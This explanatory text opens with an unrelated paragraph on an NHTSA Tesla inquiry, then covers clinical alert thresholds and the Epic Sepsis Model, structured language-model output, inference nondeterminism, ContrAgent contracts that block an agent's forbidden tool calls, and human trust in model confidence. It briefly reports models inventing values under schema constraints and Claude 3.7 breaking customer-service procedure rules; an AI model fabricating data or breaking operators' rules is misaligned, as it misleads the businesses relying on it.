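Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those about driver alerts and false detections. The answer to the question about conditions the system cannot recognise was still due on 12 August. At the time of the memo, the engineering analysis was still open and the defect was still an allegation.

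## Setting and resetting thresholds for clinical prediction models

The operating conditions of a model that predicts disease include how common the disease is among the patients. Many hospitals run models that calculate each patient's risk from their health record. If the risk is above a *threshold*, the software sends an alert, and a nurse or doctor checks the patient.

The threshold rule relies on the model's risks being calibrated. The staff plan their work around the alerts, so they rely instead on a steady number of alerts and a steady *positive predictive value* (PPV), the share of alerts that are correct.

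### The harms behind a threshold

Suppose that acting on a real case brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a false alarm does harm *H*, such as lost staff time or unnecessary antibiotics. For a patient with risk *p*, acting is worthwhile if *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*. The two sides are equal at the threshold *t*, so

*t*/(1 − *t*) = *H*/*B*.

A threshold of 0.1 gives a ratio of 1/9, which means accepting up to nine needless alerts to catch one case. A threshold of 0.2 means accepting up to four. A set of alerts therefore does more good than harm only if its PPV is above *t*.

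Hospitals often choose thresholds with a statistical formula instead, and may not notice the ratio it implies. *An interpretable machine learning algorithm enables dynamic 48-hour mortality prediction* compares two formulas for a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. Maximising the sum of *sensitivity* (the share of real cases that trigger an alert) and *specificity* (the share of other cases that don't) gave a threshold of 2.1%, with alerts on 29% of patient-days. Maximising the F1 score, which balances sensitivity against PPV, gave a threshold of 20%, with alerts on 4.5%. The first threshold is right for a hospital that would accept about 47 needless alerts to correctly predict one death, and the second for a hospital that would accept four.

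These ratios hold only if the predicted risks are calibrated. If patients with a predicted risk of 0.1 actually have a risk of 0.03, staff will check about 32 of them needlessly for each real case, instead of nine.

### The same model at two prevalences

*Prevalence* is the share of patients who have the disease. Suppose a model's alerts have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The table shows the results for 1,000 patients.

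| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 16 |
| Needless alerts | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 47% | 14% |

The model is the same in both columns, but nurses used to find a real case behind almost every second alert and now find one behind every seventh. The number of alerts falls from 170 to 114, so a manager who tracked only the workload might think the system had improved. There are now six needless alerts per real case, so if the hospital accepts at most four, the alerts do more harm than good.

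For this model, the odds that an alert is right are eight times the prevalence odds. If the staff need at least 30% of alerts to be right, the prevalence must be at least 5%, and a contract for the alerts should include that minimum.

The stated risks also become wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives the correction from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × (new prevalence odds / old prevalence odds).

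A stated risk of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 0.43. When prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, its odds fall from 0.111 to 0.020, so the correction multiplies the old odds by 0.184, giving odds of 0.079, or a risk of about 0.07. A hospital that still wants alerts at a real risk of 30% can either correct every score and keep the threshold at 0.30, or leave the scores alone and raise the threshold to 0.70, but doing both would correct for the change twice.

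The correction requires the uncorrected risks to be calibrated. It also requires the distribution of the model's inputs to stay the same among patients with the disease and among patients without it. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) describes this second requirement as the disease producing similar symptoms however widespread it is.

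### When more than the prevalence has changed

Suppose a disease becomes more common in a hospital because the patients are now older. If the model uses age, and the risk at each age hasn't changed, its scores already rise by the right amount. Correcting for prevalence as well would count the effect of age twice. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) calls this kind of change in case mix *covariate shift*. Case mix can also change in a way the model can't detect. For example, more of the patients without the disease may have another illness that produces similar blood results. Specificity then falls, and correcting for prevalence won't restore it.

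Changes in medical practice or record-keeping alter the relationship between the inputs and the outcome. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) discusses a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in newer groups of patients. One likely reason is that doctors had switched from taking six tissue samples to twelve. Another is that the model came from a trial that recorded every patient's family history, while ordinary clinics tended to record it only when it was remarkable, such as an aggressive cancer in a close relative. The same entry therefore indicated a higher risk in clinic records. Applying one correction to all the scores could fix the average risk, but the difference between patients with and without a recorded family history would still be wrong.

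A hospital may not be able to tell from the scores alone which kind of change has happened. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that a new scanner can shift a model's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence. A hospital that corrects for prevalence whenever its average score rises could therefore do so when only the scanner has changed.

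Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured the effect of changing only the prevalence. They trained networks for 30 medical image tasks, including X-rays and endoscopy, and compared results on balanced test sets with those on sets where the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and thresholds tuned on the balanced images were no longer the best.

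Temperature scaling didn't solve the problem because it can only divide the logits, and the prevalence correction adds the same amount to every logit (−1.7 in the example above). When Godau and colleagues added a constant for each class and weighted the calibration images by the expected prevalence, the error stayed close to zero. The average penalty for wrong decisions was 25% lower than without recalibration. The method needs only an estimate of the new prevalence, and it still worked when the estimate was slightly off.

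But the researchers created the shift by resampling the same collections of images, so the condition for the correction held by design. A real hospital might also have different scanners and patients, and Godau and colleagues say a check on local data is indispensable. Few researchers seem to consider prevalence. Of 53 papers that used the same image collections, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

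### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells health-record software, supplies a model that gives every patient a sepsis score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version.

In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published a test of that version on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. With alerts at a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of patients but missed two-thirds of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were right. It identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or 7% of all those with sepsis. Its AUROC was 0.63, meaning that a random patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of scoring higher than a random patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better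 than chance.

Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Malcom's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes one of the researchers, Karandeep Singh, who attributed the difference to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, only that this definition had little clinical value. The hospitals had assumed that the score predicted sepsis, but Epic had trained it to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised and billed for.

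Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, and that attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that each health system must set its own thresholds for each type of user. That advice is sound, but it doesn't rebut the study, because the AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that the hospital's operations committee had set the threshold at 6, within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended.

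Kamran and colleagues also tested whether the model's scores added to what clinicians already knew. They compared the model's performance using scores from different periods of each stay, across 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
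| Only those also before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. Much of the model's apparent predictive performance came from periods when clinicians already suspected sepsis, so many correct alerts would have been of little use to them.

The COVID-19 pandemic then changed which patients were in hospital. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, partly because hospitals cancelled planned operations. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Even if none of the absent patients would have triggered an alert, their absence alone would have raised the share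 only to 14%, so the remaining patients must have had higher scores. The study did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been right, but nurses at Michigan reported too many alerts and the hospital paused them in April 2020.

Epic released a revised sepsis model in August 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), it uses Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition of sepsis. Hospitals can train it on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026), Wong, Currey and colleagues tested the revised model on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. It outperformed the original at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. The table shows the results when each site's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases.

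| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence of sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold score | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan, while Michigan's threshold of 14 would produce more alerts at Emory.

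Prevalence doesn't explain these differences. With Michigan's sensitivity and specificity, MetroHealth's low prevalence would give a PPV of about 6%, but the actual figure was 20%. The study suggests that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before admission and performs worse at specialist centres with more complex patients. At such centres, patients without sepsis may look more like patients with it, so the condition for the prevalence correction fails.

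Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the revised model on 198,494 visits at another health system, Mass General Brigham, storing the scores without showing them to clinicians. At a threshold of 9, alerts would have caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, with a PPV of 11%. Under two other official definitions of sepsis, the PPV was 7% and 6%. A hospital that planned its staffing around the 11% PPV but judged cases by one of the other definitions would find only about half to two-thirds as many cases among its alerts as it expected.

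Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk. They report a calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3, but only 2.9% of patients had sepsis. By the usual formula, a model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a smaller error, about 0.03. The alerts did more good than harm only at low thresholds, where a hospital accepts many needless alerts for each sepsis case.

### Choosing what to change

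A hospital whose alerts are wrong too often can recalibrate the scores, move the threshold, limit the number of alerts or switch them off.

Recalibration suits a model that still ranks patients well but gives the wrong risks, which is a common problem. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years, in which discrimination stayed stable while calibration worsened. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* recommends fitting Platt scaling to 6 to 12 months of local admissions, which the hospital's data team can do without access to the model's internals.

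Small hospitals may not have enough patients for this. In *Community medical centers struggle to produce well-calibrated clinical prediction models*, Brown, Malin and Davis (2026) studied a model that predicts unplanned readmissions at a large Tennessee hospital and two smaller ones in the same network. Statistical guidelines called for 14,224 patients at the large hospital, which had 42,303. One small hospital needed 16,461 but had 3,187, and the other needed 15,299 but had 905.

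Recalibrating on the small hospitals' own data brought the predicted risks closer to the truth on average, but the results varied more from year to year. Pooling all three hospitals' data made little difference, because the large hospital supplied 88% to 97% of it. Brown and colleagues also tried repeating patients' records until the sample was large enough, which helped at the larger of the two small hospitals but not at the other. This improvement is surprising because repeated records add no new information, and three yearly comparisons are not much evidence for it. In a separate simulation with intensive-care data, adding artificial patients generated by a neural network worked best.

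Swaminathan and colleagues object to recalibrating a model before anyone knows why its predicted risks are wrong. In their example, hospital B finds that hospital A's cancer model is miscalibrated because the two hospitals grade tissue samples differently. If hospital B is about to adopt A's grading method, the original model will soon be calibrated there, and recalibrating it now would cause errors after the switch. Swaminathan and colleagues also doubt that every site can do its own validation, since about 5,000 US hospitals have intensive-care units, many with fewer than five beds. Their argument is strongest when the cause is easy to find, such as a change in coding. If the investigation will take months, the hospital must decide how to handle the alerts in the meantime.

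Moving the threshold is quicker, but whether it needs to move depends on how the hospital chose it. If the risks are calibrated and the threshold reflects the harms, it can stay the same when prevalence changes, although the number of alerts will change. A threshold chosen to maximise F1 has to move when prevalence changes. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a bedside alert system with a threshold of 0.72. In a new group of patients, discrimination and calibration were intact, but almost no predicted risk reached 0.72, and F1 was only 0.078. If the threshold were meant to reflect harms, 0.72 would mean that a needless alert was 2.6 times as bad as a missed case, which few hospitals would accept.

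A hospital should also check a new threshold on patients it didn't use to choose it. In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) used records from four US medical centres to build models that predict, before laboratory results arrive, which antibiotics will work. They chose a threshold with a PPV of 95% and tested it on the same observations, so the true PPV is probably lower. They say the threshold needs independent validation before clinical use.

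Staff can help choose the threshold if they can see the expected workload. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme that gives the clinical team the number of alerts, PPV and sensitivity at several thresholds. *From Sentiment to Signal* proposes agreeing an *alert budget* before the model is trained. In its example, software scores 20 intensive-care patients six times a day, producing 120 scores. If staff will accept two alerts a day, with at least one in three worth acting on, the software may alert on at most 1.7% of scores, and the PPV must be at least 33%. If no threshold meets both limits, the model isn't ready to use.

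An alert budget protects the staff's time, but it can be dangerous when more patients are ill. Holding the 24 hospitals to their earlier 953 alerts a day during the pandemic would have suppressed about 410 alerts a day, some of them probably for patients with sepsis. A budget therefore needs an exception for surges, such as a rule that hospitals call in more staff before raising the threshold.

Switching off the alerts is the right choice if their PPV stays below the lowest risk that the hospital considers worth acting on. It is also a reasonable temporary choice when nobody knows whether the alerts are right, as at Michigan in 2020, if staff have another way to screen patients. The hospital should decide in advance who can switch off the alerts and on what evidence.

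### When alerts change the outcomes

Once clinicians act on a model's alerts, the records no longer show what would have happened without the alerts. Suppose the model correctly gives 100 patients a risk of 40% each. All of them trigger alerts at a threshold of 30%, and treatment halves their risk, so only 20 become ill. In the records, the model seems to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital recalibrates the model to these records, similar patients will get a score of 20% and no alert. Without early treatment, 40 in 100 of them will become ill. *Beyond P-Values* (2026) warns that such feedback can make calibration drift worse.

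Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. The Sepsis-3 definition in the four-system study counted an infection only if clinicians had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order both for a patient who doesn't have sepsis. If the patient also has signs of organ dysfunction for some other reason, the alert will then look correct in the records.

A silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham avoids both problems, but only before the alerts start. Afterwards, a hospital could withhold alerts from a small random group of patients and compare outcomes, but this is hard to justify if the alerts seem to save lives. The four health systems in the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues could not run both versions silently because they depended on the alerts for patient care. The study instead compared the rate of sepsis before and after the new model was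 introduced and found no significant difference. This is somewhat reassuring, but the rate could also have stayed the same if the alerts prevented some cases and prompted orders that added others.

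## Passing language-model output to other software

A sepsis model outputs a single number, which triggers an alert if it crosses a threshold. A language model outputs text, and other software often has to extract several values from it before acting. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to read customers' emails. For each complaint, the model fills in a record with an order number, an amount and a reason, and the shop's refund software uses the record to pay the customer.

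A programmer who calls an ordinary function usually makes four assumptions about it:

- The output has a known format that the program can read.
- If the function fails, it reports one of a declared set of errors.
- Each value means what its field name says.
- The same input gives the same output.

A language model satisfies none of these by default. Engineers can now largely enforce the format, but the meaning is much harder.

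### Failures in existing programs

Programs had similar trouble with earlier machine-learning services. *Run-Time Prevention of Software Integration Failures of Machine Learning APIs* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports tests of 55 open-source programs that called cloud services to recognise objects, classify text or transcribe speech, and then acted on the answer. Of the 5,500 tests, 100 per program, 860 failed. In 566 of these, the service's output was correct but didn't match what the program needed. Only four failures crashed the program, and the other 856 produced the wrong behaviour with no error message.

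One of the programs estimated the depth of floodwater from vehicles in street photographs. It looked for the labels "Car", "Van", "Truck", "Boat" and "Toy vehicle". The service correctly labelled a car "Vehicle", but the program skipped it because that label was not on its list. Thirteen of the 55 programs had no failures, in some cases because their programmers had written a lookup table covering every label the service could return.

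More recent studies find defects of this kind in software built on language models. In *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?*, Shao, Huang and colleagues (2024) found more than three types of integration defect in 77% of the 100 open-source applications they examined, all of which combine a language model with document retrieval. Often no single line of code is wrong. *LIDL* (2026) traces 146 such defects to causes such as the wording of a prompt, the handling of earlier conversation or the parameters in a call to another tool. *LLM Code Smells* (2026) focuses on code that calls the model, where poor coding practices are easier to detect automatically.

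These studies count defects, so they don't show how often the applications fail in use. The cases in *LIDL* come from GitHub issues, where people report problems they have noticed, so silent failures are probably under-represented there. Nearly all the failures that Wan and colleagues found were silent.

### Forcing the output into a format

The flood program's developer could give a language model the five labels and require it to choose one. Programmers usually do this with a *JSON schema*. JSON is a common text format for named values, and the schema lists the fields, their types and any permitted values.

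Asking for the format in the prompt doesn't guarantee it, so many systems use *constrained decoding*. A language model produces text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe how the decoding software intervenes:

1. It turns the schema into a set of constraints, often a grammar, that determines what text may come next.
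2. Before each new token, it uses the text so far to work out which tokens the constraints allow.
3. It masks the others by setting their probability to zero.
4. It picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and returns to step 2.
5. When the record is complete, it allows the token that ends the output.

Suppose the shop's record has a field "damaged", which must be true or false. For one email, the model gives "unclear" a probability of 50%, "true" 30%, "false" 10% and all other tokens 10%. Masking leaves only "true" and "false", whose probabilities become 75% and 25%. The refund code will probably receive "true", with no sign that the most probable token was "unclear", which the schema excluded.

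OpenAI has offered output constrained to a schema since 2024. Anthropic released a test version of its own in November 2025 and made it generally available in February 2026, according to its *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025). Both companies promise output that matches the schema, but OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the documentation for these features, list exceptions and restrictions.

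| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Model refuses for safety reasons | Response has a separate refusal field | Stop reason is "refusal", and the text may not match the schema |
| Output reaches the length limit | Record may be incomplete | Record may be incomplete |
| Optional fields | Not allowed, but a field can be null | Allowed, but they come after all required fields |
| Minimum and maximum values | Supported, except in fine-tuned models | Not supported |
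| Fixed list of values | No values outside the list | Capitalisation may differ from the list |

The last row would matter to the flood program because the program compares labels exactly. Anthropic warns that the change usually affects the first letter of a word after a space, so "Toy vehicle" could become "Toy Vehicle". The program would then skip the object, just as it skipped the car.

The first two rows are errors that a consumer has to handle, but they aren't reported the way errors usually are. Anthropic's service returns a refusal with status code 200, which normally means success, so a program that checks only the status code will try to read the refusal as a record. Truncation can also result from the constraints themselves. Ted Sanders of OpenAI explained, in a comment quoted by the developer Simon Willison in 2024, that a model can go wrong and keep printing valid output until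 it reaches the length limit, without ever closing the record. The refund code should check why the output stopped before reading any of it.

### How well constrained decoding works

Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas, mostly from real software, and tested six constrained-decoding systems on them. They distinguished whether a system accepts a schema from whether it then produces a valid record for it. The table shows some results for schemas with 10 to 30 fields and with 100 to 500 fields.

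| | Accepted, 10–30 fields | Valid record, 10–30 fields | Accepted, 100–500 fields | Valid record, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 100% | 65% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 90% | 86% | 60% | 41% |
| XGrammar | 91% | 79% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 30% | 29% | 9% | 9% |

OpenAI's system rejected most schemas but nearly always satisfied those it accepted. XGrammar accepted far more but often failed to satisfy them. Rejecting a schema is safer than accepting it and producing output that violates it, because the programmer learns about the rejection before the software is in use. In a separate test suite covering 45 features of JSON Schema, XGrammar allowed invalid records for 38 features. Guidance allowed them for only one, but it couldn't process some of the schemas for 25.

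The percentages aren't a fair ranking of the companies. Geng and colleagues ran the open-source systems with a small, one-billion-parameter model and OpenAI's system with OpenAI's own model. The benchmark also comes from the Guidance project, whose system did best. The tests date from January 2025, and current versions may support more features.

Researchers disagree about whether the constraints make answers worse. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that requiring formats such as JSON reduced models' ability to reason. Kurt replied that the decline came from poor prompts and schemas. Masking could plausibly cause errors, as in an example from Geng and colleagues in which a model is about to write "89,000" where the format doesn't allow a comma. With the comma masked, the model may add an extra zero and write "890000".

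Geng and colleagues repeated three reasoning tasks using Kurt's prompts and an eight-billion-parameter model. On school mathematics problems, accuracy was 80.1% without constraints and 81.6% to 83.8% with them. On the other two tasks, the constrained systems matched the unconstrained model or beat it by up to 3.3 points. Some of the gain may come from answers that the unconstrained model got right but gave in the wrong format.

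In all three tasks, the record had a "reasoning" field before the "answer" field, so the model could work through the problem before answering. If a record has only an answer field, the model can't do this unless it reasons before starting the record. The experiment therefore supports Kurt's claim for well-designed schemas, at least with one small model, but it doesn't show that every schema is harmless.

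That design can also fail in current products. If a programmer makes the reasoning field optional, Anthropic's service moves it after the required answer, so the reasoning comes too late to improve the answer. Anthropic also warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning may trigger a refusal, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

### Valid records with wrong values

A customer writes to the shop: "My kettle arrived broken and I'd like my money back." The schema requires an order number, an amount and a reason, and the model returns

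`{"order_number": "48213", "amount": 39.99, "reason": "damaged"}`.

The record matches the schema, but the email contains neither an order number nor an amount. When the model reached the order number field, the constraints allowed only text that could be part of an order number, so it had to produce one. OpenAI's documentation warns that a model may invent values when the input doesn't fit the schema.

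The shop should let each field be null and tell the model to use null when the email doesn't give a value. The model can still invent an order number, so the refund code should look the order up, check that it belongs to the sender, and take the amount from the shop's own records. The shop then relies on the model only for what the shop can't look up, such as the reason for the complaint.

A stricter format can lead a model to invent more values. In one of OpenAI's examples, a program extracts a calendar event from the sentence "Alice and Bob are going to a science fair on Friday." The date field accepts any text, so "Friday" is valid, but most calendar software couldn't use it. If the programmer requires a full date and the prompt doesn't include today's date, the model can only guess, and the calendar will accept the guess.

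*The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) therefore scores the accuracy of each value separately from compliance with the schema. According to the paper, JSONSchemaBench concentrates on which schemas a system can handle and how fast, so a high score there is weak evidence that the order number is right. A team can separate the two in its own tests by including emails that lack some of the required information and counting how often the model returns null.

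### Different answers to the same request

Language models usually pick each token at random, according to the probabilities they assign to the possible tokens. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Programmers often set it to zero and expect identical output for identical input.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) reports that a large open model gave 80 different answers when asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were the same for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

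The cause is how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds 4 and 4 first, the total is 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order of addition changes the result, and when two tokens have almost the same probability, a tiny change can reverse their ranking.

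The order of the additions varies mainly because the number of requests that the server processes together varies. The software chooses the fastest way to divide up the additions for each batch size, and the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, so other customers' traffic can change the shop's record. Many people had attributed the variation to a graphics processor's parallel calculations finishing at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab showed that this isn't the main reason, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gives exactly the same result.

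The lab fixed this by writing routines that always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version. The developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

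Guaranteeing identical answers can also slow service for users who don't need them. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests, only one of which required determinism. All 11 had to use the slower routines, and total output fell by 56%. *LLM-42* instead generates all text at full speed, then checks it and redoes the parts that differ, but only for requests that need determinism.

*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the fast routines and fixes the batch size instead. It processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy entries to the batch to keep its size constant while the model generates text. In one test, a generation step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with fixed-order routines and 32.6 with CoRun.

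They also state their guarantee as a contract that the output doesn't depend on which other requests are running, the order in which requests arrive or a request's position in the batch. The contract assumes that the model weights, settings, hardware, software and division of work between processors stay the same. A shop that rents a model through a cloud service usually can't check these assumptions, and the provider may change any of them.

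Like batch size, *prefix caching* can change a model's output. Servers that use it save their calculations for the earlier part of a conversation and reuse them, which changes how they divide up the additions. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tested its effect on 80 tasks in which a model called software tools over several turns, sending requests one at a time to rule out batch effects. With caching off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. For one model, turning caching on changed the output in 37% of tasks. It changed the output in 83% of tasks when the model's weights were compressed to four bits, as they often are on smaller computers.

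If a token in a tool call changes, the tool may return something different, which can change everything the model does next. On school mathematics problems, the study found that some answers became right and others wrong, with no detectable overall change in accuracy. This may not affect software that needs good answers on average, but it does affect software that needs to repeat a particular answer. Saving the request isn't enough to reproduce the output, because the request doesn't include the contents of the cache.

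Suppose the shop's record also includes a short summary of the complaint. The refund code prevents double payments by ignoring records identical to ones it has already processed. A network connection fails after a refund, and the system reads the email again. If the second summary differs by one word, the code pays twice. The shop can prevent this without a deterministic model by saving the first record and identifying each refund by the order and the email. This also prevents double payments when a new version of the model words its summaries differently.

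### Contracts over an agent's tool calls

A language-model *agent* acts by calling tools, such as one that looks up an order and another that pays a refund. A schema can ensure that each call has the right fields, but it can't express a rule that depends on earlier calls, such as requiring approval before a refund.

Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, apply assume-guarantee contracts to sequences of tool calls. Their system, ContrAgent, treats the agent as the component. The tools, the user and any other agents are its surroundings. One example contract assumes nothing and guarantees that approval comes before any refund and that no refund exceeds $42. In logical notation, this can be written as

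(¬refund **U** approval) ∧ **G**(refund → amount ≤ 42),

where **U** means "until" and **G** means "always". ContrAgent converts each contract into a small program that keeps track of what has happened so far and checks each proposed call before the tool runs. If the agent has approval but proposes a refund of $50, ContrAgent blocks the call and returns a message explaining why, so the agent can try something else.

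This rule limits the amount of each refund but not the number of refunds, so an agent with approval could pay $42 ten times. The shop would need another contract to limit the number, which ContrAgent supports. The "until" also requires approval to occur eventually, so a conversation only about delivery times would violate the contract when it ended. Xiao and colleagues give another form of the rule that allows sessions with no refund.

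ContrAgent was tested on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and hotels. The written procedures allow some tasks and forbid others.

| | Allowed tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the procedures | 91% | 32% |
| Procedures in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

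With a weaker model, putting the procedures in the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent therefore offers a considerable advantage to consumers of the agent's output, since its blocking depends much less on which model the agent uses.

The contracts did less well on recorded runs from 23 other agents, catching about 75% of 5,435 runs that broke the procedures. Xiao and colleagues attribute the misses to rules that no contract covered. They wrote the contracts with help from a language model and had people review them, so someone still has to notice when a rule is missing. Two of the three researchers are also affiliated with Sponsio Labs, whose software ContrAgent builds on.

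Contracts can also reveal violations that a test of the final result misses. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the field, but it completed none of them four times without breaking at least one rule. Many of the violations were of a minor rule against sending the user text and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19% to 59% of tasks four times with no violation. A team therefore has to decide which rules matter before using such a figure to judge an agent.

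ContrAgent can check only what appears in the tool calls and related data. It could compare the account in a refund request with the customer's account and block a refund for someone else's order. But if the model misread the email and recorded a kettle that arrived late as one that arrived broken, the call would still have the right fields, approval and an amount below $42, so ContrAgent would allow it.

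## Presenting confidence to people who act on it

The online shop could have an employee read each refund record before paying. If the employee also had the email, they might notice that a kettle recorded as broken had only arrived late. But a person's assumptions are harder to specify than a program's. The refund code treats every record the same way, while an employee who checks the first fifty carefully and finds no mistakes may approve the rest at a glance.

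People also judge reliability by things that specifications don't mention. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes three signals of a language model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to its tokens, the confidence it states in words, and cues in its behaviour. It notes that users rely on the last two. They also rely on past successes. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example that we would expect a friend who is finicky about grammar to be good at constructing sentences too. People form beliefs about language models in the same way, but a model that answers one question well may fail on a related one.

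People's habits and skills change with use. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) found, over more than 100,000 scans for blood clots in the lungs, that radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots an AI system flagged, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have stopped checking. The review *Artificial intelligence in advanced endoscopic imaging* describes doctors who had worked continuously with AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. A team's assumption that people will catch the model's errors may therefore stop being true by the second year.

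### What people infer from an answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people can judge a language model's answers from its text. They calculated the model's confidence from its token probabilities but did not show it to participants. Each of the 301 participants saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

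The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct answer received a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and type of question | Model's own confidence | People's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 75% | 59% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 75% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini, short answer | 78% | 59% |

The models' token probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. People's estimates were also less well calibrated than the models', a difference that Steyvers and colleagues call the *calibration gap*. On the multiple-choice questions, this gap arose mainly because people overestimated how often the models were right.

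In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length and wording of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting wrong answers. Wording also had a strong effect. People gave the lowest probabilities to answers that began "I am not sure", higher ones to those that began "I am somewhat sure", and the highest to those that began "I am sure".

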